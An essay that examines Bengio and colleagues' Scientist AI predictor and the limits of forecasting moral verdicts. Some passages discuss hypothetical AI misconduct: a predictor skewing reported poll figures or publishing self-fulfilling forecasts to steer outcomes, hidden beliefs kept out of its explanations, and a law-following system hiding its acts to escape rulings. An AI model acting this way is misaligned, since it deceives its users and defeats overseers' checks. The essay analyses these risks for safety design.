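Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues want to build a predictor that is not trained to give advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Scientist AI would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would not try to please anyone or change the world. The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the data and training more precisely.

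The designers mainly want to stop AI systems from acquiring goals, and they discuss moral opinions only briefly. But their design includes an explicit method for learning from the sentence "torture is wrong" without learning to repeat it.

### Following one sentence through the system

Suppose that a columnist called Ana Ruiz writes "Torture is wrong" in a newspaper. An ordinary language model would learn from her column by predicting its words. In the design that Bengio and colleagues describe in 2026, software first turns the sentence into a record with a source, a place and a date:

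Ana Ruiz wrote in the Daily Post on 4 May 2024: "Torture is wrong."

They call such a record a communication act. It is true as long as Ruiz wrote the sentence, even if she didn't mean it.

The software reserves a different syntax for direct measurements, proven statements, and the outputs of programs that have been run. This category is small. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio classifies tweets and even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts.

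The predictor then learns probabilities for statements that are either true or false. For a statement y and background information x, its answer should come as close as possible to

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here Dₙ is the set of n records, and P₀ gives the probabilities before the system uses any records. These starting probabilities are higher for simpler theories. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, a theory whose description is ten bits longer than another's starts about a thousand times less likely.

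To explain why Ruiz wrote her sentence, the system needs statements that are not in any record. Researchers call these latent, or hidden, variables. A component called the Explainer proposes some, such as "Ruiz has interviewed former prisoners" or "Ruiz believes that torture is wrong". The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and training adjusts these estimates so that together they account for the records. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Bengio, describes the training as a search for the combination of possible facts that best explains both what people said and the verified facts.

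Training never uses the effects of the predictor's answers. Suppose the predictor forecasts that 90% of voters would call torture wrong, and a parliament bans torture as a result. The training algorithm can't reward or penalise the predictor for the ban, and developers can't choose one version of the predictor over another because its answers led to better laws. Later training data may include the ban, but only as an ordinary record of an event.

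A user could ask the finished predictor how likely a random adult in this country is to say that torture is wrong. The answer is a verdict forecast, which doesn't require a view about torture. The user could also enter "Torture is wrong" in the syntax for facts and ask for its probability. It is much less clear whether the system should answer that.

### Does the design take a side in ethics?

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that sorting text in this way requires taking a side in a philosophical dispute, because the designers would have to assume either that moral claims are true or false, or that they are neither.

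The authors reply that communication acts avoid the problem. The claim that Bengio said "Hello!" is true or false, even though "Hello!" itself is neither. "Red is the best color" has the grammar of a factual claim but expresses a preference, so they would record it the same way. Whatever people believe about ethics, they can agree that "A said 'torture is wrong'" is true if A said it. The authors add that if moral claims do have truth values, the system is not guaranteed to reach the moral truth. Their argument for its accuracy covers only claims that are determinately true or false.

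This reply works for the records, but the system also has to explain them, and requirement 4.6 of the same paper governs the explanations. Whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts a claim x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hidden variables. Without this requirement, the system might learn only what people tend to say, and Bengio wants users to be able to ask what the AI believes rather than what a human would say. This is useful for a claim like "the Earth is flat", but for a claim like "torture is wrong", the requirement seems to give the system a moral opinion of its own.

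The paper's definitions prevent an outright contradiction. Only a valid statement, meaning one that describes a determinate property of the world, has a truth variable, but a communication act can contain any utterance, even one that makes no claim about the world. Requirement 4.6 therefore does not apply to "Hello!", and it applies to Ruiz's sentence only if "torture is wrong" is a valid statement. The paper counts a sentence about rain in Montreal in 2030 as valid and "Red is the best color" as not valid, but it doesn't classify moral claims, so whoever builds the software will have to do so.

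### Giving "torture is wrong" a probability

There is a good case for treating moral claims as valid statements, because people argue about them, change their minds, and draw conclusions from them. For example, if all torture is wrong, then torturing this prisoner is wrong. A predictor could track these connections without treating any claim as certain. It might give "torture is wrong" a probability of 0.98 and "eating meat is wrong" a probability of 0.40.

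Such numbers would depend heavily on why the system thinks people make moral claims. Suppose that it starts at 0.5 and then reads the independent opinions of ten people, who all call torture wrong. If it assumes that each would say so with probability 0.9 if torture is wrong and 0.6 if it isn't, the odds that torture is wrong become

(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

which is a probability of about 0.98. But if it assumes that horror at pain would lead people to say so with probability 0.9 in either case, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. For claims about rain, one could use a rain gauge to check how often people are mistaken. No instrument measures wrongness, so it is hard to see how the records could reveal what people would say about torture if it were acceptable.

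Bengio and colleagues assume that hidden facts will usually be good explanations of what people say, because states of the world generally cause people's beliefs and one fact can explain many statements. If a compound is poisonous, that explains a doctor's report, a warning label and a worried letter. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts don't explain moral judgments in this way. When someone sees children set fire to a cat and judges it wrong, we can explain her judgment by what she saw and how she thinks, without assuming that it was wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that we often do explain events by moral facts, for example when we say that opposition to slavery grew partly because slavery in the Americas was worse than earlier forms. If Harman is right, the predictor's probability for "torture is wrong" will mostly reflect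 its starting assumptions.

The hidden variable might also acquire the wrong meaning. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every case, so the predictor has to learn what "wrong" means from how people use the word. In 2026, they argued that a mistaken meaning would usually fit the data badly across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. But "most people disapprove of torture" would fit many sentences about torture being wrong. It fails mainly on sentences that reformers write, such as "Most people accept this, but it is wrong", which would contradict themselves if "wrong" meant unpopular.

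The paper requires the predictor to express such ambiguity as uncertainty. Suppose that it gives 60% weight to the reading "most people disapprove", under which the statement is 98% likely, and 40% weight to a reading that doesn't depend on opinion, under which it is 50% likely. The answer is

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.50 ≈ 0.79.

A user who saw only 0.79 could not tell how much of it was an opinion poll.

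Suppose a predictor gave a high probability to "torture is wrong", read as a claim whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The predictor would then have adopted a moral opinion in one sense, at least if a moral judgment is a kind of belief. This would not break the designers' rules. They call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in the consequences of its answers, and a system can have a belief about torture without having a stake in those consequences.

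### Recording only attitudes

The designers could instead treat "torture is wrong" like "red is the best color". The system would store that Ruiz said so, and its hidden variables would include "Ruiz disapproves of torture" but not "torture is wrong". It could then forecast what a jury or the public will say, but it could not estimate whether they are right. This version comes closest to reporting moral opinions without adopting them.

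Designing an AI this way doesn't require assuming that moral claims lack truth values. A developer might believe that there are moral truths and still not want a machine to estimate them. But the paper excludes sentences only if they don't describe a determinate property of the world, so excluding moral claims as a precaution would require another rule.

A rule for separating factual claims from moral ones would be difficult to write. "Torture produces unreliable confessions" is a factual claim, and "Torture is wrong" is a moral one, but "The guards were cruel" and "Solitary confinement is torture" are harder to classify. If the system treats "cruel" as a description, it will estimate how likely it is that the guards were cruel, and so answer much of the moral question it was designed to avoid. McDowell would say that no neutral rule can separate the descriptive part of "cruel" from the evaluative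 part. Even if he is wrong, somebody has to decide how to classify thousands of such words, and two reasonable people would decide differently.

A compromise would be to keep the moral variable during training but never release its probability. The design already has a layer that can withhold answers, although the paper uses it to block answers that would make a human-defined harm too likely. Users would then receive only forecasts of opinion, but the system would still estimate whether torture is wrong, and that estimate could affect its forecasts.

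One proposal for public access would make opinion reports harder to get. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests that it may be enough to let the public ask questions only in "fact mode" and to forbid questions about how agents behave. Read literally, this would block "What share of voters would call torture wrong?" and allow "Torture is wrong" if it counts as a valid statement. The rule is aimed at requests such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, so it may not be meant to exclude surveys. But a public service for forecasting moral verdicts would need an exception for survey questions, and probably a ban on direct moral questions.

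### Telling a chatbot to report opinions only

A much cheaper approach is to instruct an existing language model to report what people think and leave out its own view. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar instruction, "only make true statements". People given that instruction sometimes still lie or make mistakes, so a model that imitates human text may also produce falsehoods. Similarly, people summarising public opinion often let their own views affect the summary, and a model that imitates them may do the same. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, describes current models as answering the way some persona would, even if they represent the truth internally.

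| | Language model told to report opinions | Scientist AI as designed |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from Ruiz's sentence | Which words are likely in such a text | That a named person wrote the sentence on a given date |
| What separates opinion from fact | An instruction in the prompt | The syntax of the data and the question |
| Role of users' approval in training | Developers often reward answers that raters prefer | None |
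| Own answer on torture | Yes, if someone asks | Only if "torture is wrong" has a truth variable |
| Current state | Widely used and tested | Under development |

The labels on the data could improve forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat it, while Scientist AI would learn more about the people who write it. The same should happen if a campaign posted "torture is acceptable" a million times, as long as the software recognised that the posts came from one campaign. If it counted them as the views of a million people, its forecast of public opinion would be badly wrong.

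Developers who only want to forecast verdicts can take the simpler approach of fine-tuning a language model on survey results, as Suh and colleagues did. Such a model may still contain moral opinions from its earlier training, but its developers never have to decide whether "torture is wrong" can be true. Scientist AI's developers have to decide this because their system is supposed to find out what is true as well as what people say.

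### Can a predictor lack aims?

A system whose outputs are called predictions may still have aims. A predictor that favoured torture could report that 60% of voters oppose it when the real figure is 85%, which would make a ban look riskier to politicians. Even a system whose only aim was accuracy might try to make the world easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues base their answer on how a system is trained rather than on the word "prediction". In 2025 they called a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with log loss has no such preference, because its score depends only on how well its probabilities fit the data. It acquires one if a developer counts errors on one class double. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would learn from a fixed set of records, so it could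 not improve its score by changing the world.

The 2026 paper makes this more precise with a symmetry condition. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes itself true. Accuracy therefore can't decide between these forecasts, and a predictor with a goal could exploit this. To steer the number towards 5, it would forecast 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. If f(z) is the forecast when the number is z, the symmetry condition requires

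f(z) + f(−z) = 1.

Steering towards 5 breaks this rule, because f(3) and f(−3) would both be 0.75. But steering towards 0 is consistent with it, since f(3) would be 0.25 and f(−3) would be 0.75. The paper acknowledges this gap. It requires only the training process to be symmetric, because an unfinished predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The authors group possible predictors by how large their training errors are. R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. Then

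chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. But the authors say neither number can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 bad approvals for each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together. For example, if 1% of predictors consistently failed to see flattery as harmful, that same 1% might approve every flattering reply. They agree that such a systematic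 misunderstanding would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

The training argument is a better answer than the label, because others can check whether a training process rewards the effects of a predictor's answers. It does not rule out every hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could contain beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations. They also note that a user could turn a predictor that has no aims into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then doing it.

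### What exists so far

The arguments for Scientist AI are much further along than the system itself, which Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the new paper as the nonprofit's mathematical framework. The paper reports no experiments with a working system. It lists requirements for the software that labels the text but gives no algorithm, and its accuracy claims assume enough data and computing power. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that the methods they hoped to use for generating theories had been tried only in narrow domains, where a small network could produce the whole theory.

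Fornasiere and colleagues say they are testing each component at increasing scale. According to Wiblin, LawZero has two experimental tracks and has raised about $35 million, but training a full-scale system from scratch would be expensive. In the short term, the 2025 plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to check the actions of other AI systems. The fine-tuned version could inherit that model's moral opinions, which is one reason to train one from scratch.

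Bengio and colleagues recommend testing whether a predictor distinguishes "x is true" from "someone said x", by putting the same claim in both forms and checking the answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. For moral claims, researchers could also give the predictor records of 1,000 people who were paid to call torture acceptable. The predictor should then assign a higher probability to those people saying that torture is acceptable, but its probability for "torture is wrong" should barely change.

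## What can a forecast of moral verdicts not decide?

A hospital with a perfect forecaster of moral verdicts would still have to decide what its nurses may tell dying patients. The forecaster could predict that 70% of the public will call the nurse's lie acceptable, and a survey could find exactly 70%. It could be equally accurate for every other case and population the hospital tries, and the hospital would still have that decision to make.

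### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality first argue about what is the case and then, without explanation, draw conclusions about what ought to be. He found this step "altogether inconceivable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no "ought" follows logically from premises containing only "is". Hare, who wrote about moral words in inverted commas, was one of the philosophers who called this Hume's Law.

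If Hume's Law holds, a more accurate forecast doesn't help show whether the lie is acceptable, because "exactly 70% accept the lie" is still an "is" statement, like "roughly 70% accept it". Adding the premise that whatever most people accept is acceptable would let us conclude that the lie is acceptable, but that premise is itself an "ought".

Some interpreters think Hume meant only that nobody could first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, because the discovery requires feelings of approval and disapproval. On their reading, someone who has had those feelings, and so has moral concepts, can then reach particular moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect observers. Hume often argues this way. If they are right, a hospital manager could use a forecast of people's approval as a premise, but a machine that had never approved of anything might lack the concepts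 to draw the conclusion.

The philosopher Francis Snare observed that, on the dominant reading, Hume must also assume that no purely factual statement is a moral one. People who define wrongness in terms of what someone disapproves of reject that assumption.

### Verdicts as evidence

Verdicts can be evidence about right and wrong even if they don't logically imply that anything is right or wrong. Similarly, a doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't imply that the patient has it, but it raises the probability that the patient does, and agreement among several doctors raises it further.

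The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge independently has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. The binomial formula used earlier for the 11-person panel then gives the chance that the majority is right. For 101 judges, that chance is about 0.98 if p = 0.6 and about 0.02 if p = 0.4. Condorcet's theorem states that if p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of judges grows. By the same formula, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half.

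Everything therefore depends on p, which the hospital can't estimate from a forecast of verdicts without an answer key.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that common causes still link their votes. Voters may have read the same evidence, learned the same concepts, or sat in the same overheated room, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

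Suppose that everyone judges the nurse from the same written summary. Three summaries in four are fair, and people who read a fair one are right 70% of the time. The fourth leaves out something important, and its readers are right only 30% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, but a large group no longer does so well:

| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, with shared summaries | Each right 40% of the time, independently |
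|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

A million judges would do no better than 0.75, because a misleading summary misleads nearly every large group that reads it. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general theorem of this kind, in which large groups are fallible but better than small ones.

Shared error matters even more for someone who wants to learn from a particular verdict distribution. Suppose that the hospital starts out undecided and then hears that 70 of 100 people accept the lie. If the judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that the lie was acceptable become

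(0.6 / 0.4)^(70−30) ≈ 11 million to 1.

With the shared summaries, the odds that the lie was acceptable are only 3 to 1. We would expect a 70 to 30 split if the lie was acceptable and the summary was fair, or if the lie was unacceptable and the summary was misleading, and fair summaries are three times as common as misleading ones. No sensible person would be sure about the nurse at odds of 11 million to 1 after one survey, so in practice we all assume something closer to the second calculation. It is hard to estimate how often a whole population gets a question like this wrong.

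Condorcet's theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer, and critics doubt that moral questions do. According to the encyclopedia, though, the theorem doesn't require moral facts independent of all human attitudes, because a standard constructed by a society would be enough. But the standard has to exist before the vote. If the vote itself made the lie acceptable, the majority could never be wrong, and there would be no prior answer for its verdict to be evidence of.

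### If approval makes an act right

Some ethical theories accept roughly that last possibility. In a simple form of moral relativism, an act is wrong for a society's members if the society's moral standards forbid it. A perfect forecast of the society's verdicts would then come close to a moral conclusion.

A forecast still falls short, because people can misapply their own standards. Residents of a town that takes promises very seriously might accept the nurse's lie only because nobody mentioned that she had promised never to lie to this patient. The lie may well be wrong by the town's own standards, even though a forecast that most residents will accept it would be correct. A relativist also has to account for a town that splits 70 to 30, which may have two moral standards instead of one. And the nurse belongs to a profession, a country and perhaps a church, whose standards can conflict.

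Another family of theories defines right and wrong by the reactions of an ideal judge. On one interpretation of Hume, calling a trait good means that a suitable spectator would approve of it. Roderick Firth developed a modern version in the early 1950s, in which the observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and has no personal stake. If "wrong" means "such an observer would disapprove", a correct forecast of the observer's disapproval is itself a moral conclusion.

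Firth's observer is hypothetical, however, so no one can survey it. The 100 members of the public whose answers are being forecast know only some of the facts and may themselves have been lied to by a nurse. To use the theory, a forecaster would have to predict what people would say if they were much better judges than they are.

### Predicting what better judges would say

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose training AI to predict moral judgments. They begin with a surgeon who told them he was woken at 3 a.m. after a fatal car crash and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would receive the victim's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A useful forecast would show what he would have decided with a clear head and all the charts in front of him.

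Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice. He argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it, and that if they knew more they would find it unjust and unacceptable. This is a forecast of verdicts that people had not given, but researchers can test it by informing some people and asking them again. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that found support for it.

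For kidneys, they first ask people which features of patients should and should not affect who gets one, edit the answers into a list, and check it with new participants. They then present pairs of patients in which the features conflict, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who doesn't. Participants choose one patient or flip a coin, and the coin flips show which differences they consider too small to matter. Finally, a learning algorithm finds the model that best predicts each participant's choices. This resembles the regression for driverless cars, except that participants supply the features and each gets a separate model.

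In preliminary surveys, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant should count in deciding who gets a kidney. The vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion, wealth and political beliefs should not. Participants disagreed about mental health, criminal records and how many children or elderly relatives depend on the patient. Many also wanted transplant centres to consider things that most kidney exchanges ignore, such as whether patients had caused their own disease.

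So far this predicts ordinary verdicts. To predict better ones, the researchers suggest measuring how much each source of error affects people's choices and then correcting for it. Each correction requires somebody to decide what counts as an error:

| Source of error | Proposed way to measure it | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change | Which information is relevant, and how much is enough |
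| Confusion | Describe patients by three, six or nine features | Whether a changed choice shows confusion or a sensible response to context |
| Bias | Hide a feature, or compare how often otherwise similar patients of different races get the kidney | Which features ought not to matter |

The last row is the most troublesome. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* counts a judgment as biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it, and deciding which features should not affect it is a moral judgment. The researchers avoid imposing their own answer by relying on the features that participants rule out. This works well for race in their surveys because nearly everyone agrees. In a segregated town fifty years earlier, participants might not have ruled out race, and the supposedly unbiased forecast would have kept their prejudice.

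Where participants disagree, the choice of what to treat as bias can reverse the result. Suppose a model has learned to add 0.06 to a patient's score for each extra year the patient would live and 0.5 for each dependent child. Patient B would live ten years longer than patient A, but A has two children and B has none. If children count, A's score is higher by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the predicted probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60. If somebody classifies sympathy for parents as a bias and removes it, B's score is higher by 0.6 and the probability of choosing A falls to about 0.35. Both forecasts come from the same data, which cannot show whether sympathy for parents is a bias.

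Emotion raises a similar problem. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct for anger, disgust and fear when these make people fixate on a few of the relevant facts. But in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, a vivid description of suffering made people about 10 points more willing to break a rule. One could say that the description distorted their judgment, or that they learned from it how bad the suffering was.

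The corrected forecasts are also harder to check. A survey can test a forecast of what people would say after an hour of reading about kidney disease, but nobody can survey people who are free of every error. A forecaster's record with real people therefore supports a forecast less as the imagined judge becomes more ideal.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept some of these limits. They treat the judgments of idealised people as evidence, but don't assume those people would always be right. They also want the surgeon to keep the decision. He would use a model trained on hundreds of his own choices, and if its forecast differed from his judgment at 3 a.m., he would have a reason to stop and think or to call a colleague. He would be getting a second opinion based on how he judges when better rested, so nobody would have to choose a population for him. But they also propose combining individual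 models into a model of a group, which does require choosing a population. They say it is not clear which of several competing ways to combine the models is best.

### The choices left to the hospital

The managers at the nurse's hospital have a perfect forecaster and want a rule about comforting lies. They have to decide at least four things before they can get one from a forecast: whose verdicts to forecast, what those people should know, how to combine their verdicts, and how high the combined number must be for the managers to act.

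Suppose that the forecaster gives these figures for the lie:

| Population | Accept | Reject | Rule: allow what a majority accepts | Rule: block anything that 25% reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 70% | 30% | Allow | Block |
| Hospice nurses | 80% | 20% | Allow | Allow |
| Hospice patients | 45% | 55% | Block | Block |

The same forecast of the public's verdicts leads to opposite decisions under the two rules. Majority rule gives every person's verdict the same weight. A hospital that needs the trust of nearly everyone who comes in might prefer the second rule, which avoids acts that a quarter of them find unacceptable. But the second rule favours whatever happens when the hospital blocks an act. If 30% also think it cruel to tell a dying woman that her son has been killed, the rule also blocks telling her, and the nurse has to find a way to say nothing about his death.

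The populations in the table matter as much as the rules. One might favour the nurses because they have seen many deathbeds. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge better than others, but argues that nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, so everyone else could fairly object to being ruled by them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals, so it has some claim to having its values represented. Patients have a different claim, because they would be the ones lied to.

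What people know about a case can affect their verdict more than who they are. In the version of the story where the nurse had promised never to lie to the woman, only 20% of the public accepted the lie. If the hospital leaves the promise out of its description, even a perfect forecast will only predict how people judge the lie when they don't know about the promise.

Averaging people's ratings can reverse the result of a yes-or-no count. If the 70% who accept the lie rate it +1 on a scale from −4 to +4, and the 30% who reject it rate it −3, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A hospital that goes by average ratings would forbid a lie that most people accept.

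With three options, following the majority can be impossible. Suppose that one-third of the public would give a kidney to Ann before Ben before Cal, one-third to Ben before Cal before Ann, and one-third to Cal before Ann before Ben. Two-thirds prefer Ann to Ben, two-thirds prefer Ben to Cal, and two-thirds prefer Cal to Ann. Condorcet discovered this paradox too. Even with a perfect forecast of everyone's preferences, any choice of recipient would leave most people preferring one of the others.

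### Setting the threshold

The hospital may also care about a single uncertain verdict, such as whether a professional tribunal would find the nurse guilty of misconduct. Let the probability of that be r. If the hospital allows the lie and the tribunal condemns it, the cost is A. If it forbids a lie that the tribunal would have cleared, the cost is F, which includes the distress of a woman who learned in her last hour that her son was dead. Forbidding the lie has the lower expected cost when

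rA > (1 − r)F, or r > F / (A + F).

The threshold is 0.25 if a condemned lie is three times as bad as a needless prohibition, and 0.10 if it is nine times as bad. With a forecast of r = 0.15, the hospital would therefore allow the lie in the first case and forbid it in the second. The ratio reflects how much the hospital cares about a patient's peace of mind compared with a nurse's career and its own reputation.

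Designers of AI systems face the same choice. Scientist AI has a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would make some harm too likely. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the threshold is "a normative choice" for society, which has to decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the threshold as a number that comes from outside the system. They compare the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. If answering raises the probability of a harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by

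ln(0.03 / 0.97) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.12.

A threshold of 1 would block this answer, and a threshold of 1.5 would release it. People also have to specify which events count as harms. Bengio would have them do this in ordinary language, because he thinks nobody could write a good mathematical definition of harm. The predictor would interpret their description and become less certain where it is ambiguous, which protects against some misunderstandings.

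### Using predicted rulings to limit AI

One could try to leave these choices to the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, since agents that can do an expert's work on a computer can also commit crimes that require the same skills. A natural way to do this is to have the agent predict how a judge would rule on an act before it acts. Legislatures and courts have already settled many disputes about whose views count and how to combine them, and they have more authority to do so than a company that trains models.

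Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to answer patients' messages, and the dying woman writes to ask where her son is. Before answering that he is on his way, the system estimates the probability that a judge would find the answer unlawful. This is hard to estimate because courts can't easily judge the conduct of something with no legal status. A blog post by the Institute for Law & AI describes two ways around this problem. Legislators could place legal duties on AI systems, without necessarily giving them rights, or the system could assess whether the same act would be illegal if a human did it.

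Other choices remain. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list several that designers have to make:

- which country's or region's law applies, for example where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is
- which areas of law count, such as contract, criminal or constitutional law
- whether to interpret rules by their wording or by their purpose
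- how much assurance of compliance to require, from a probability to a formal guarantee

The answer to the woman could depend on whether one follows the wording or the purpose. Similarly, the tribunal's members could clear or condemn the nurse depending on how they read her profession's code.

Requiring a level of assurance raises the threshold problem again. Suppose a system acts only when the chance of an adverse ruling is below 1 in 10,000. If it sends 50,000 messages a day, each just under that limit, about five a day will be unlawful on average. A limit on the total risk per day would be stricter, but it might stop the system from answering patients at all.

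If the system predicts only whether a court will actually rule against it, it can lower that risk by hiding what it did, much like Holmes's bad man. Its designers would want it to predict how a judge who knew everything it knows would rule. That judge is hypothetical, so some of the difficulties with the surgeon's ideal self apply here too.

Case law can also lack a relevant precedent. In a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic raised actions so unlike those in past cases that the law would not settle whether they are allowed, and wanted someone to consider such actions seriously. These gaps should be less common for fraud or theft, which have many precedents. A predicted ruling on the sale of a memory, by contrast, might be little more than a guess about how an individual judge would rule.

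Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a minimum that other approaches to ethics should build on. This fits most laws against harming people, but law has sometimes required serious wrongs. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a system that perfectly predicted what federal judges would condemn, and refused to do it, would have refused to help people escape from slavery.

### Forecasts that change the verdict

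A forecast can also affect the verdicts it predicts. If the hospital announces that 70% of the public will accept the lie, some people who were unsure may decide that it must be all right. Computer scientists call a prediction that influences its own outcome a performative prediction.

Suppose that 50% of the public would approve of the lie if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast q makes the approving share

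s = 0.40 + 0.3q.

Publishing the figure of 50% would make it false, because 55% would then approve. The table shows what would happen after this and other forecasts:

| Published forecast | Share that then approves | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 12 points too low |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points too low |
| 57% | 57% | None |
| 70% | 61% | 9 points too high |
| 90% | 67% | 23 points too high |

A forecast q comes true only if q = 0.40 + 0.3q, so q = 0.40 / 0.7, or about 0.57. A forecaster could find this number by trial and error. If it published 70%, the result would be 61%. Publishing 61% would then give 58.3%, and publishing 58.3% would give 57.5%. Each error would be 0.3 times the one before.

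The hospital thus has two accurate forecasts about the same lie, 50% if it keeps the forecast secret and 57% if it publishes. Under majority rule, publication turns an even split into a clear majority in favour of the lie. The hospital cannot use any scoring rule to decide whether to publish, since each forecast would get the best available score in its own circumstances.

If people react strongly enough to a forecast, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose people follow the crowd, so that 80% approve if the forecast is above 50% and 20% approve otherwise. Forecasts of 80% and 20% would both be perfectly accurate, so the forecaster would in effect choose which moral view prevails. Bengio gives the example of an election in which voters trust an AI so much that they elect whichever candidate it names.

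In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what will happen if the system publishes a given forecast, so each possible forecast has one answer. Separate software then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is safer. This seems much better than leaving the choice to an opaque network. But a criterion that ranks 20% approval of the nurse's lie above 80% includes a moral judgment about the lie, and auditors can check only whether the software applied the criterion.

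There may also be no forecast that would come true, because people may like to defy predictions. If 40% approve after a forecast of 50% or more, and 60% approve after a lower one, every forecast misses by at least 10 points. The paper suggests choosing a forecast with the smallest possible error.

### When opinion should move

Repeated forecasts could slow changes in moral opinion. Suppose that 70% of the public accepts comforting lies today, and that arguments about patients' rights would lower this by 3 points a year. Each year the hospital publishes last year's figure as its forecast, and acceptance settles halfway between that figure and the one the arguments alone would have produced. Acceptance then falls by only 1.5 points a year, so majority support ends in the fourteenth year instead of the seventh.

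The forecaster's yearly error would be 1.5 points instead of 3, because it had helped keep opinion near its last estimate. Someone who judged it only by accuracy would count this as an improvement.

Publishing forecasts can also have the opposite effect. If many nurses privately object to lying but each believes she is almost alone, an accurate forecast may encourage them to speak up. Neither effect is good or bad in itself, since moral opinion can get worse as well as better. Whether the hospital should welcome a slower decline in support for comforting lies depends on whether the lies are acceptable.

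A forecaster that learns from past verdicts also has difficulty predicting moral change. When people first opposed slavery, few around them agreed, and some of their most effective arguments and testimony did not yet exist. A system trained on the verdicts of the time would probably have predicted that slavery would remain accepted. It might have detected that people who read accounts by former slaves tended to change their minds, but only after enough people had written and read them. If governments had treated the system's forecasts as settling whether slavery was acceptable, people would have had less reason to write the accounts that eventually proved those forecasts wrong.

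The perfect forecaster we began with would not make this mistake. It could predict that only 20% of people will accept the nurse's lie in fifty years, compared with 70% now. The hospital's managers might then want to adopt the later view early, as people in 1750 would have done well to adopt the view of slavery that prevailed in 1900. But they would first need a reason to think that people will have learned something about lying to the dying, and not just become less tolerant of it. A forecast of the arguments that will change people's minds would help more than the percentage, because the managers could judge those arguments for themselves.
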